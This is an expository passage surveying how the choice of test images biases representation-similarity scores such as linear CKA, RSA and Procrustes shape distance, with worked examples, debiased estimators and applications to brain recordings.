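# How the choice of test images affects representation-similarity scores, and which measures give stable estimates

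## Similarity scores and the ways they depend on test images

A representation-similarity score measures how alike two layers of artificial neural networks are. To compute one, a researcher shows the same test images to both networks, records each layer's responses, and compares them. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) wanted such a score to find out whether networks that start training from different random weights develop similar layers, and whether layers can be matched between networks with different designs. Neuroscientists ask similar questions using a brain recording in place of one of the networks. The scores remain in routine use. For example, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports two of the most common, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel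 alignment (CKA), as a check on its main comparison of vision models with visual cortex.

A similarity score depends on the test images as well as the two layers being compared. Changing the images changes the score, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot. Researchers nevertheless usually measure similarity on a single dataset, as Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*.

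### A layer as a table of responses

When a network processes an image, each of the N units in a layer produces one number, its activation. The layer's activations for M images form a table X with M rows, one per image, and N columns, one per unit. The second layer's activations for the same images form a table Y, which also has M rows but often a different number of columns.

Convolutional layers apply the same set of channels at every position in an image, so researchers must also choose how to arrange those positions in the table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes two options. Researchers can count each channel at each position as a separate unit, which makes the table very wide, or give each position its own row, which makes it very long.

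The rows of X and Y match because both networks saw the same images, but the columns do not. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a layer whose units have been renumbered. The numbering is arbitrary, so the layer is still the same, but subtracting the renumbered table from the original entry by entry can leave a large difference. For two separately trained networks, there may be no correct way to match the units. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) describes the two systems as differing in width, with no dimension of one having a counterpart in the other, so there are no matching dimensions to correlate.

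One way to compare two layers is to measure the similarity between each pair of images within each layer, then compare those similarities across the two layers. Another is to find the rotation that best aligns one layer's representations with the other's.

### Linear CKA, RSA and Procrustes similarity

All the formulas below start from centred tables: from each column, subtract that unit's average over the M images. The Gram matrix of a layer is then the M by M table of inner products between its responses to each pair of images,

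K = X Xᵀ for the first layer, and L = Y Yᵀ for the second.

An entry Kᵢⱼ is large and positive when images i and j push the layer away from its average response in the same direction. The representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, holds distances instead:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where xᵢ is the layer's response to image i.

With Euclidean distance, the two tables contain the same information, since Dᵢⱼ² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Both are M by M however many units the layer has, so layers with different numbers of units can be compared directly.

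Linear CKA compares the Gram matrices. Its ingredient is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is essentially the average product of matching entries:

HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (M − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' Gram matrices, with each matrix written out as a single list of numbers. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes it this way. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the sum in HSIC equals the sum of squared inner products between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. Comparing the layers by pairs of images therefore gives the same result as comparing them by pairs of units, and it doesn't require matching individual units across layers.

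RSA compares the RDMs. It takes the M(M − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of each and correlates the two lists:

RSA = Spearman correlation between Dᵢⱼ(X) and Dᵢⱼ(Y), over all pairs i < j

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank before correlating, so only the order of the distances matters, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes. The result lies between −1 and 1. RSA is a family of scores, because the analyst chooses the distance. Klabunde and colleagues recount that its originators used the correlation between two response patterns. Euclidean distance is a common alternative.

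Procrustes similarity keeps the original tables and rotates one onto the other. The shape distance is what remains after the best rotation:

d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the layers differ in width, one can pad the narrower table with columns of zeros. The minimum has an exact solution in terms of the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the layers vary together along successive pairs of directions. Dividing out the overall size of each table gives a cosine similarity between 0 and 1, and linear CKA has a closely related form:

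Procrustes cosine = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / ( ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖ )

Linear CKA = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Williams and colleagues compare CKA with the Procrustes cosine. CKA squares the singular values, so the few strongest shared directions affect it more than they affect the Procrustes cosine.

Rotating a layer's responses changes neither linear CKA nor the Procrustes measures. It also leaves RSA unchanged when the distance is Euclidean, but not generally when the distance is a correlation across units. Multiplying all of a layer's responses by one positive constant changes none of the three scores, but it does change the raw shape distance d, which is why the cosine version divides by size. Stretching some directions more than others does change the scores. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling of features, and even duplicating a feature, among the things that change linear CKA.

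Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should be unaffected by rotations of a layer's responses but should change when the responses are stretched unequally. Renumbering the units is a special case of rotation, so a score should be unaffected by at least some rotations, and rotations preserve every distance and inner product between images. Unequal stretching should matter because networks trained from different random weights tend to share their large directions of variation, and a score that ignores size misses that agreement. They also argue that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, such as the older method of canonical correlation analysis, fails when there are too few test images. If a layer has at least as many units as there are images and its responses have full rank, the score is the same whatever the layer contains. Some convolutional layers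 have more units than their training set has images, so a meaningful score for them would require more images than the whole training set provides.

Linear CKA, RSA and the Procrustes cosine avoid that collapse, but their formulas don't correct for a poor choice of images. Khaous and Wisniewski observe that every argument about rotation or scale concerns what a measure does with the M rows after someone has chosen them.

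### Five images worked by hand

In a simple example, two layers with one unit each process the same five images. Layer A responds with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Layer B responds with 2, 1, 4, 3 and 10.

Both averages are 4, so the centred responses are −3, −2, −1, 0, 6 for A and −2, −3, 0, −1, 6 for B. The squares sum to 50 in each layer. The products of matching entries sum to 6 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 36 = 48. With one unit per layer there is only one singular value, and it is 48. The Procrustes cosine is therefore 48/50 = 0.96, and linear CKA is 48²/50² = 0.92. (For one-unit layers these are always the absolute value and the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.)

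RSA uses the ten distances between pairs of images. For pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5, the distances are 1, 2, 3, 9, 1, 2, 8, 1, 7, 6 in layer A and 1, 2, 1, 8, 3, 2, 9, 1, 6, 7 in layer B. The correlation between the ranks of the two lists, with tied values given their average rank, is 0.78.

Now leave out the fifth image and repeat the arithmetic. The sum of products falls to 3 and each sum of squares to 5.

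| Images used | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| All but the first | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| All but the fifth | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.07 |

Dropping the first image hardly matters. Dropping the fifth turns two nearly identical layers into two that RSA rates as unrelated.

The fifth image has this much influence because both layers respond to it far more strongly than to any other image. It supplies 36 of the 50 units of squared response in each layer, which makes it a small-scale example of what the literature calls dominant images. The numerator of linear CKA, 48² = 2304, is a sum over 25 cells, and the cell that pairs the fifth image with itself contributes 36 × 36 = 1296, more than half. RSA uses ranks, which limit the effect of an extreme value but don't remove it, because the fifth image enters four of the ten distances and those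 four are the largest in both layers. If both layers had responded to the fifth image with 1000 instead of 10, linear CKA would exceed 0.9999, while RSA would stay at 0.78.

The layers' centred responses differ by 1 on each of the first four images and are equal on the fifth, so the raw shape distance is 2 with or without the fifth image. The normalised scores measure this difference relative to a total, and the fifth image changes only that total.

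The example shows that a single image can largely determine a score, but it does not rank the measures. For these layers, linear CKA is the square of the Procrustes cosine, so CKA's fall from 0.92 to 0.36 and the cosine's fall from 0.96 to 0.60 are the same change on two scales. A different set of five numbers could make another measure look better.

### The population value and the estimate

Researchers rarely care about the particular images they used. They care about photographs in general, or at least about the source from which the images came. The population value is the score that would result if one could show the networks every image the source could produce, each weighted by how often it occurs. Williams and colleagues write the basic ingredient as an integral. If f(z) and g(z) are the two layers' responses to an image z, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that image, then

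∫ p(z) f(z)ᵀ g(z) dz ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ f(zᵢ)ᵀ g(zᵢ)

The left side can't be computed for natural images because p(z) has no known formula, but the right side needs only M sampled images. Substituting such sample averages into the measure's definition gives the plug-in estimate, which most software returns.

An estimate can differ from the population value because of variance or bias. Variance is the spread of the estimates across repeated draws of images from the same source. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the population value. For example, two unrelated layers of one unit each have a population CKA of 0. The plug-in estimate is a squared correlation, which cannot be negative, so chance correlations do not cancel out when estimates are averaged. Its average over draws of M images is exactly 1/(M − 1), which is 0.25 for five images and 0.01 for 101. Averaging over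 many sets of five images would remove the variance but not the bias of 0.25.

The problem grows in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), raw scores can be systematically biased when there are few samples and many dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias in CKA. The usual remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out each image's comparison with itself. Procrustes similarity is biased for a different reason. The rotation Q is chosen to fit the sampled images best, and with many units and few images it also aligns chance patterns in the sample, which makes the layers look more similar than they are.

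Kornblith and colleagues cite a proof that the plug-in estimate of HSIC approaches its population value at a rate of 1/√M, where M is the number of test images, so halving the error takes about four times as many images. The rate alone is not enough to calculate the error for a given number of images. CKA is also a ratio built from three HSIC estimates, each with its own error.

### Three kinds of stability

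People who call a similarity score stable may have any of three things in mind.

"Stable" may mean that a score has low variance, so it changes little when someone redraws the images from the same source. This sense matters to an experimenter who wonders whether a colleague with a fresh sample would get the same number. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues (2023) treat the test conditions in RSA as a random sample from a population and ask how much the result would vary over repeated experiments. They explain that the textbook formula for a standard error does not apply because a new image adds a whole row of distances to the RDM, and those distances are not independent of one another.

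They may instead mean that the score drifts little as M grows. Drift mostly reflects bias, and a score can drift a lot even when it varies little between samples of the same size. Williams and colleagues compared two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using more and more of its test images. When they counted every channel at every position as a separate unit, the shape distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole test set. When they allowed rotation only among the channels, the distance levelled off with fewer images. They also found that measures with more freedom to align the layers needed more images to level off, as expected if the alignment fits chance features of the sample. In the first case, a researcher who repeatedly drew 1,000 images could have obtained similar distances each time, all of them too low.

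In the remaining sense, a score is stable if it changes little when the source of the images changes, say from photographs of animals to satellite pictures. Changing the source changes the population value, so neither more images nor a corrected estimator will make the two scores agree. Ciernik and colleagues give the example of two vision models that are highly similar on a dataset of raccoons and dissimilar on one of sunflowers. They computed linear CKA for pairs of models drawn from 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. A high correlation means that pairs that are relatively alike on one dataset are relatively alike on the other. The scores themselves can still differ, so a high correlation is not enough to show that a reported score of 0.8 will hold on new images.

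Work on speech suggests that the choice of test items can affect similarity comparisons much more than the number of items. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA across fifteen languages to test whether trained speech models reproduce the acoustic layout of vowels better than simple spectral features do. The trained models led by 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that lead by 0.146 on average. Varying the number of vowels from five to twenty-eight changed it by 0.005. Each item in their comparison pools many recordings of one vowel, whereas an item in most vision studies is a single image, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer.

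Stability in all of these senses is not enough to make a measure good, because a measure that returned 0.5 for every pair of layers would also be stable.

Researchers who accept that scores depend on the test images disagree about what to do. Some would correct the estimator and use more images. Others would use a distance whose error is mathematically understood, or focus on choosing the images carefully. Still others would treat the images as a random sample and report the uncertainty along with the score.

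## The case for correcting the estimator and using more images

The linear CKA score of two layers often falls as a researcher adds test images, even when every image comes from the same source. Much of this change is bias, which arises because the HSIC formula used in CKA includes each image's comparison with itself. A corrected formula has existed for well over a decade and takes little extra computation. Once a researcher uses it, most of the remaining variation is ordinary sampling error, which can be reduced by adding images, and running more images through an artificial network is easy. On this view, researchers whose scores drift with the number of images can keep using CKA, but should use the corrected estimator and a larger sample.

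### Why plug-in CKA is too high

Plug-in HSIC sums the products Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ over all M² cells of the two Gram matrices. On the diagonal, where i = j, each product is the squared length of one layer's response to an image times the squared length of the other layer's response to the same image. These products are never negative, so they raise the total even when the layers are unrelated. Off the diagonal, the products for unrelated layers are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel.

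The population value has no such diagonal. It is an average over two independent draws, and a source of natural photographs practically never yields the same image twice. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, work out the difference. Let k(x, x′) and l(x, x′) be the two layers' inner products for images x and x′, and let E stand for the average over draws. If each unit's population average is zero, then

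average plug-in HSIC = E[k(x,x′) l(x,x′)] + (1/M) · ( E[k(x,x) l(x,x)] − E[k(x,x′) l(x,x′)] )

The first term is the population value and the rest is bias. The bias shrinks as 1/M, but it can still be large because the average over images paired with themselves can be much larger than the average over pairs of different images.

To estimate the size of the bias, suppose each layer has N units and every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers are unrelated, so their population CKA is 0. Each Gram entry is a sum of N products. The products in a diagonal entry are squares, so they add up to about N. The products in an off-diagonal entry have random signs, so their sum averages 0 and the square of that sum averages N.

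Between the two layers, the M diagonal cells contribute about N² each and the others cancel, which gives MN². Within one layer, the diagonal again contributes MN², but the off-diagonal entries now enter as squares and cannot cancel. There are about M² of them, averaging N each, and they add M²N. The other layer has the same total, so

linear CKA ≈ MN² / (MN² + M²N) = N / (N + M)

For two unrelated layers of 2,048 units, this gives 0.67 with 1,000 images, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.02 with 100,000. (With one unit per layer, the approximation gives 1/(M + 1), close to the exact 1/(M − 1) given earlier.)

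When the layers have different widths N₁ and N₂, the score becomes 1/√((1 + M/N₁)(1 + M/N₂)), and the bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 images to compare a 2,048-unit layer with two layers unrelated to it, one with 512 units and the other with 2,048. The first scores about 0.48 and the second about 0.67, only because the second is wider. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives the same dependence on width divided by number of images, and shows that the inflation persists when the layers do share a signal.

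Real layers are less extreme, because their units are correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance. A common count of effective dimensions is the participation ratio,

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal directions. It equals N when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. If all images evoke responses of similar length, the calculation above goes through with γ in place of N.

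| Images | Plug-in CKA, 2,048 independent units | Plug-in CKA, 100 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

So the figures for random data are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The condition about length matters, though, because if both layers respond very strongly to the same few images, the diagonal products grow and so does the bias.

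### The corrected estimator

The usual correction is the unbiased HSIC estimator from *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2012), which used HSIC to choose the features on which a set of labels depends most. Kornblith and colleagues adopted this estimator for CKA in an updated version of their paper.

Population HSIC, written with inner products that nobody has centred yet, has three parts:

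HSIC = E[k(x,x′) l(x,x′)] − 2 E[k(x,x′) l(x,x″)] + E[k(x,x′)] · E[l(x,x′)]

The last two parts do the centring. Chun and colleagues explain that an estimate of each part is unbiased if no image fills two roles in the same product. The three parts therefore need two, three and four different images respectively.

To get there from the Gram matrices, first set both diagonals to zero and call the results K̃ and L̃. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows, and R and S the sums of all their entries. The estimator is

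HSIC₁ = 1/(M(M − 3)) · [ Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ − (2/(M − 2)) · Σᵢ rᵢ sᵢ + R·S / ((M − 1)(M − 2)) ]

The sum of K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ measures agreement over pairs of different images. The sum of rᵢ sᵢ multiplies each image's total similarity to the others in one layer by its total in the other layer. Subtracting this second sum removes agreement that arises only because some images resemble everything else in both layers. Adding the product R·S restores an overall average that the subtraction removes one time too many. Even with the diagonals zeroed, rᵢ sᵢ still contains products such as K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ in which image j appears twice. The divisors M − 1, M − 2 and M − 3 make these leftovers cancel on average, but they also mean the formula needs at least four images.

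Debiased CKA uses the new estimate in all three places:

debiased CKA = HSIC₁(K, L) / √( HSIC₁(K, K) · HSIC₁(L, L) )

Take the two one-unit layers from the earlier worked example, with responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 2, 1, 4, 3, 10. With centred responses, which leave the result unchanged, the bracket is 936 − 912 + 208.3 = 232.3 between the layers and 1106 − 929.3 + 208.3 = 385 for each layer with itself. The corrected score is the ratio of these two values, 0.60, compared with a plug-in score of 0.92.

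| Images used | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All but the first | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| All but the fifth | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Removing the fifth image makes the plug-in score drop sharply and the debiased score rise to its maximum. Neither score is reliable. HSIC₁ is correct on average over many draws of images, but with only four or five images, a single draw can give almost any score. The correction is therefore useful only with a large sample, which is the other half of the proposal.

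### Large samples in small batches

A large sample creates a practical problem, since the Gram matrix of 100,000 images has ten billion entries. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, avoid it with a minibatch version of CKA. They split the test set into batches of 256 images, compute the three HSIC₁ values on each batch, average each of the three over all the batches, and divide only at the end:

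minibatch CKA = mean HSIC₁(K, L) / √( mean HSIC₁(K, K) · mean HSIC₁(L, L) )

The HSIC estimates are averaged before dividing because an average of unbiased estimates is still unbiased. As batches accumulate, the three means approach the population HSIC values, and the final score approaches the same value whatever the batch size. If a researcher computed CKA on each batch and averaged the scores, the error from dividing would stay at its 256-image level. Plug-in HSIC would produce a much larger error. For unrelated layers of 2,048 independent units, CKA would settle at 2,048/(2,048 + 256), or 0.89, however many batches were used.

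Batching also discards information, because it never compares images in different batches. One pass over 10,000 images compares each image with only 255 of the other 9,999. Nguyen and colleagues accumulated their averages over ten passes to let the estimate converge.

### Trials on brain recordings

The plug-in estimator's bias is a bigger problem for brain data than for most comparisons between artificial networks, because brain experiments use few images and record many measurement channels. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, compares the plug-in and debiased scores on brain data.

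The first experiment compared a fixed random table of 1,024 rows, representing images, and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed at zero. Plug-in CKA rose with the number of columns, from about 0.07 to about 0.71 according to the approximation quoted in the paper. It cannot rise further here because the fixed table has only as many columns as rows. When both tables have many more columns than images, the score approaches 1.

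Murphy and colleagues used recordings from THINGS, a public collection of human brain responses to photographs of objects. The functional MRI data covered three people and 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record the brain's magnetic fields, covered three people and 1,854 images. The researchers compared these recordings with each layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and CORnet-S, a network whose stages imitate those of visual cortex. They did this in three conditions: with images and brain responses correctly paired, with the brain responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and with random numbers in place of the brain responses.

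Plug-in CKA was high for the random numbers. For the real recordings, it rose from early to late layers, and it rose in nearly the same way after shuffling. Correct pairing added a little to the MRI score and nothing to the MEG score. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data. With correct pairing, it was small but positive for MRI and zero for MEG.

Without the shuffled condition, a researcher using plug-in CKA would have reported that both networks resemble the brain more and more in their later layers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the plug-in score reflects some general structure of brain responses as well as responses to particular images. A simpler explanation is that the shuffled recordings and the random numbers differ in their effective dimensions. Shuffling preserves the correlations among measurement channels, so the shuffled recordings have few effective dimensions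 and a moderate bias, while independent random numbers have as many dimensions as channels and a large bias. This would also explain why giving the random numbers the same means and spreads as the real channels made no difference, because the channels were still independent.

Debiasing also changed the comparison between brain regions. The twelve MRI regions ranged from 60 measurement points in one person's left fusiform face area to 1,104 in another's primary visual cortex (V1), so the plug-in bias differed between regions. With debiased CKA, early visual regions matched early network layers best and later regions matched later layers, as other studies had found with other methods. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the rows, the debiased score for V1 fell gradually, while the score for a place-selective region that had shown no alignment before shuffling did not change.

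The zero for MEG is weaker evidence. Murphy and colleagues expect that more data or different preprocessing would make an alignment easier to detect, so their result doesn't show that the networks and the MEG signals are unrelated.

### When a recording covers only some of the units

Chun and colleagues accept the correction for images but disagree with Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Debiased CKA gives zero for random tables because it corrects for the sampling of images. If the true similarity is above zero and the recording covers only some of the units, the score still depends on how many units were recorded.

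The cause mirrors the problem with images. HSIC is also a sum over pairs of units, and a layer's HSIC with itself includes every unit's comparison with itself. In a small sample from a large population of neurons, these self-pairs make up too large a share of the total. They inflate the denominator of CKA but not the numerator, whose pairs always take one unit from each system. The score therefore comes out too low. For units scaled to equal variance, and leaving aside sampling noise in the HSIC values, Chun and colleagues find

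average debiased CKA ≈ CKA / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/N₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/N₂) )

where N₁ and N₂ are now the numbers of recorded units. In one of their simulations, both populations have 300 effective dimensions and are perfectly aligned. With 200 recorded units from each, the formula gives 0.40 instead of 1, and no number of images will raise it. Their own estimator skips the self-pairs of units as well as those of images, and it recovers a value near 1.

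They then analyzed recordings from two monkeys with 1,046 and 960 electrodes in V1 and two later visual areas, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). To check the estimators against a known answer, they split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two groups, which should agree perfectly on average. On 2,000 images, debiased CKA was well below 1 and varied with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator was close to 1 even with few electrodes. When they compared the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

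Those figures change how comparisons with artificial networks are interpreted. Late network layers resemble IT less than early layers resemble V1, but the two monkeys' IT areas also resemble each other less than their V1 areas do. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, Chun and colleagues find the networks about equally close to V1, V4 and IT. The correction made little difference for V1 but a large one for V4 and IT, where the older estimates had not levelled off even when every electrode was used.

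In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) reach the same conclusion in a different way. They show that when few neurons are sampled, the weaker principal directions in the sample no longer line up with those of the full population, which lowers CKA. Their method for recovering the population score assumes that the variances along successive directions decline as a power law, a stronger assumption than Chun and colleagues need.

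None of this applies when a researcher records every unit in two artificial layers and wants to know only about those layers. Kang and colleagues note that an artificial network, unlike a brain, can be analysed in its entirety. Correcting for missing units when none are missing would do harm. In a layer whose units are uncorrelated, for example, all of the layer's HSIC with itself comes from units paired with themselves, so removing those pairs leaves a denominator of about zero. The correction is relevant when a researcher keeps a random subset of units to save memory, or asks what networks of a certain design would represent at any width.

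The correct score for the two tables of independent random numbers depends on what is being estimated. With N units and M images, their plug-in score is about N/(N + M). If the goal is to compare two particular layers, the correct score is the one they would get with unlimited images, which is 0, so the plug-in score is too high. If the images are fixed and the units are treated as a sample, the correct score is the one with unlimited units. In that limit, every image is equally dissimilar from every other in both Gram matrices, so the correct score is 1 and the plug-in score is too low. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that plug-in CKA need not converge to the correct value when the numbers of images and units grow in proportion.

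### The error that remains

Debiased CKA still has some bias, even for whole layers. HSIC₁ is unbiased, but CKA divides one HSIC₁ value by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun and colleagues expand the ratio and find that the leftover bias depends on the variances of the two estimates in the denominator and on how all three estimates vary together. For a whole layer, it shrinks as 1/M, the same rate as the bias that debiasing removes. The leftover bias seems modest. In their simulations, averaging HSIC over 500 repetitions before dividing hardly changed the scores, except for their own estimator when it used very few units.

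Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no formula can remove this bias completely. In their construction, every unit of one system has the same response pattern, and each unit of the other has that pattern with probability p and an unrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is then p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). The average of any estimator over samples of units is a polynomial in p, but the true CKA is not, so the two cannot be equal throughout any range of p.

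Their proof relies on sampling units, but a similar argument works for whole layers and sampled images. Take two layers of one unit each. The first unit responds to images with +1 or −1, equally often. The second gives the same response as the first on a fraction p of the images, and on the rest it gives +2 or −2 independently of the first. The population CKA is p²/(4 − 3p), which is not a polynomial in p either. The average of any estimate from M images is a polynomial in p, so no such estimate can be unbiased for every p.

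The theorem only slightly weakens the case for correction. It rules out an estimator that is exactly right on average for every possible pair of layers, but researchers can tolerate a bias of 0.001. The theorem matters more to anyone who wants guaranteed error bounds, so Xiong and colleagues use centred kernel distance, which leaves out the division.

Debiased scores can also be negative, because estimates for unrelated layers should average about zero, so some must fall below it. A score of −0.01 therefore means roughly the same as +0.01. Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging brings back some of the upward bias that the correction removes. A score near zero doesn't prove that two layers are independent. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of how drugs act on cells, gives both warnings alongside the formula.

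Adding more images also does not correct for a sample that over-represents some kinds of image. *Contravariance Theory* points out that if the researcher knows each item's probability of entering the sample, weighting by the inverse of that probability can correct the score. However, weighting cannot restore a kind of feature that is missing from the sample altogether.

### What recent papers use

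Chun and colleagues describe the estimator of Song and colleagues as the current version of CKA in both deep learning and neuroscience. Recent papers support this, though their sample sizes vary widely. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses debiased linear CKA and gives the standard reason, that CKA is otherwise biased upward for independent high-dimensional layers. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) use it in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* to compare language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of captions and images. The correction could matter a great deal at that sample size, since two unrelated layers of 1,024 independent units would get a plug-in score of 0.5. Wang and colleagues also clip extreme activations and scale every response to the same length, so that no single item contributes an outsized diagonal term.

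*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) both corrects the estimator and uses a large sample, computing debiased CKA on 25,000 images for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units. With that many images, the plug-in bias for unrelated layers of those widths would be at most about 0.08, so the sample size had already removed most of the bias. In a control with shuffled pairs, the debiased score was no higher than 0.00054.

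Not all studies correct the estimator. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2024 that plug-in CKA was still appearing in publications five years after the paper that introduced CKA to the field. They also cite several studies that use CKA to compare networks with brains, or to train networks to be more brain-like, without specifying whether they used the debiased version.

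## The case for distances whose error can be bounded

Debiasing removes most of CKA's upward bias, but a researcher with 1,000 images and a score of 0.6 still cannot calculate how far that score might be from its population value. Some researchers would therefore start with a measure whose error they can provably bound for a given number of images. They also want a true distance, so that the scores between many networks are consistent with one another. Candidates include shape distance and centred kernel distance (CKD), which adds and subtracts the same three HSIC values that CKA combines by division.

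### Consistent distances between many networks

A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Many similarity scores break this rule when researchers convert them to dissimilarities by subtracting them from 1. Suppose the Procrustes cosine is 0.87 between layers A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. Subtracting from 1 gives 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, so the route through B totals 0.26 and is shorter than the direct route. Converting each cosine to its angle instead gives 30°, 30° and 60°, which satisfy the inequality.

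Williams and colleagues prove that this angle and the raw shape distance always obey the triangle inequality. The rule matters most for clustering and nearest-neighbour searches, which assume that two networks close to a third are also close to each other. To see how often older measures violate it, the researchers compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, which form 1,128 pairs. The direct distance was longer than the route through some third region for 17 pairs with 1 minus the Procrustes cosine, and for 14 with RSA based on Spearman correlation. Violations were more common among closely similar image classifiers, affecting 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs at an early layer.

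CKA also fails to give a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but Williams and colleagues show that the angle whose cosine is CKA does obey it. Researchers who want consistent distances can therefore keep CKA and use this angle, so the case for switching measures depends mainly on sampling error.

### How variance falls with more images

HSIC averages over pairs of images, and M images form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 images. These pairs are not independent measurements, because they share images. With 1,000 images, each pair has an image in common with 1,996 other pairs, and a single odd image affects 999 pairs. We therefore can't assume that the variance falls as 1/M², as it would if the pairs were independent.

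Statisticians analyse such averages with the theory of U-statistics. A U-statistic takes a function φ of a few sampled items and averages it over every set of different items in the sample. The average is unbiased because no set repeats an item. Its variance is the covariance between two of its terms, averaged over all ways of choosing the two. Xiong and colleagues explain this as counting collisions, which are items that two terms share. Two terms that share no items are independent, so their covariance adds nothing to the variance.

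When φ is a function of two images, two randomly chosen pairs share one image with probability of about 4/M, and both images with probability of about 2/M². Therefore

variance ≈ 4V₁/M + 2V₂/M²

V₂ is the variance of φ over pairs of images. V₁ is the variance across images after averaging φ over all possible partners. The V₁ term usually dominates, so the variance falls as 1/M and the typical error as 1/√M. The corrected HSIC estimator works the same way but uses sets of four images, which raises the probability that two sets share exactly one image to about 16/M.

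If V₁ is zero, only the 1/M² term remains. Statisticians call this the degenerate case, and it occurs for HSIC when two layers are unrelated. Suppose two layers have one unit each, with normally distributed responses that have variance 1 and correlation r. The population HSIC is then r². For r = 0.5, increasing the number of images from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the corrected estimate tenfold, from about 0.11 to 0.011. For r = 0, the degenerate case, the same increase reduces it a hundredfold, from about 0.014 to 0.00014.

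CKA is a smooth function of three HSIC estimates, so for related layers its variance also falls as 1/M once M is large enough. It is hard to know how large M must be. Xiong and colleagues note that existing theory describes the error of CKA and RSA well as the amount of data grows without limit, but gives no realistic bounds when both images and units are limited samples.

### The error of shape distance

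Shape distance involves a search for the best rotation, so it isn't an average over sets of images and the U-statistic formula does not apply. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, bound its error in another way. They start from a form of the squared distance that no longer mentions the rotation:

ρ² = Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂ − 2‖Σ₁₂‖*

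Tr Σ₁ and Tr Σ₂ are the total variances of the two layers. Σ₁₂ is their cross-covariance, a table with the average product of each unit in one layer with each unit in the other. The nuclear norm ‖Σ₁₂‖* is the sum of its singular values. (On a sample, ρ² is the squared shape distance d² from earlier, divided by M.)

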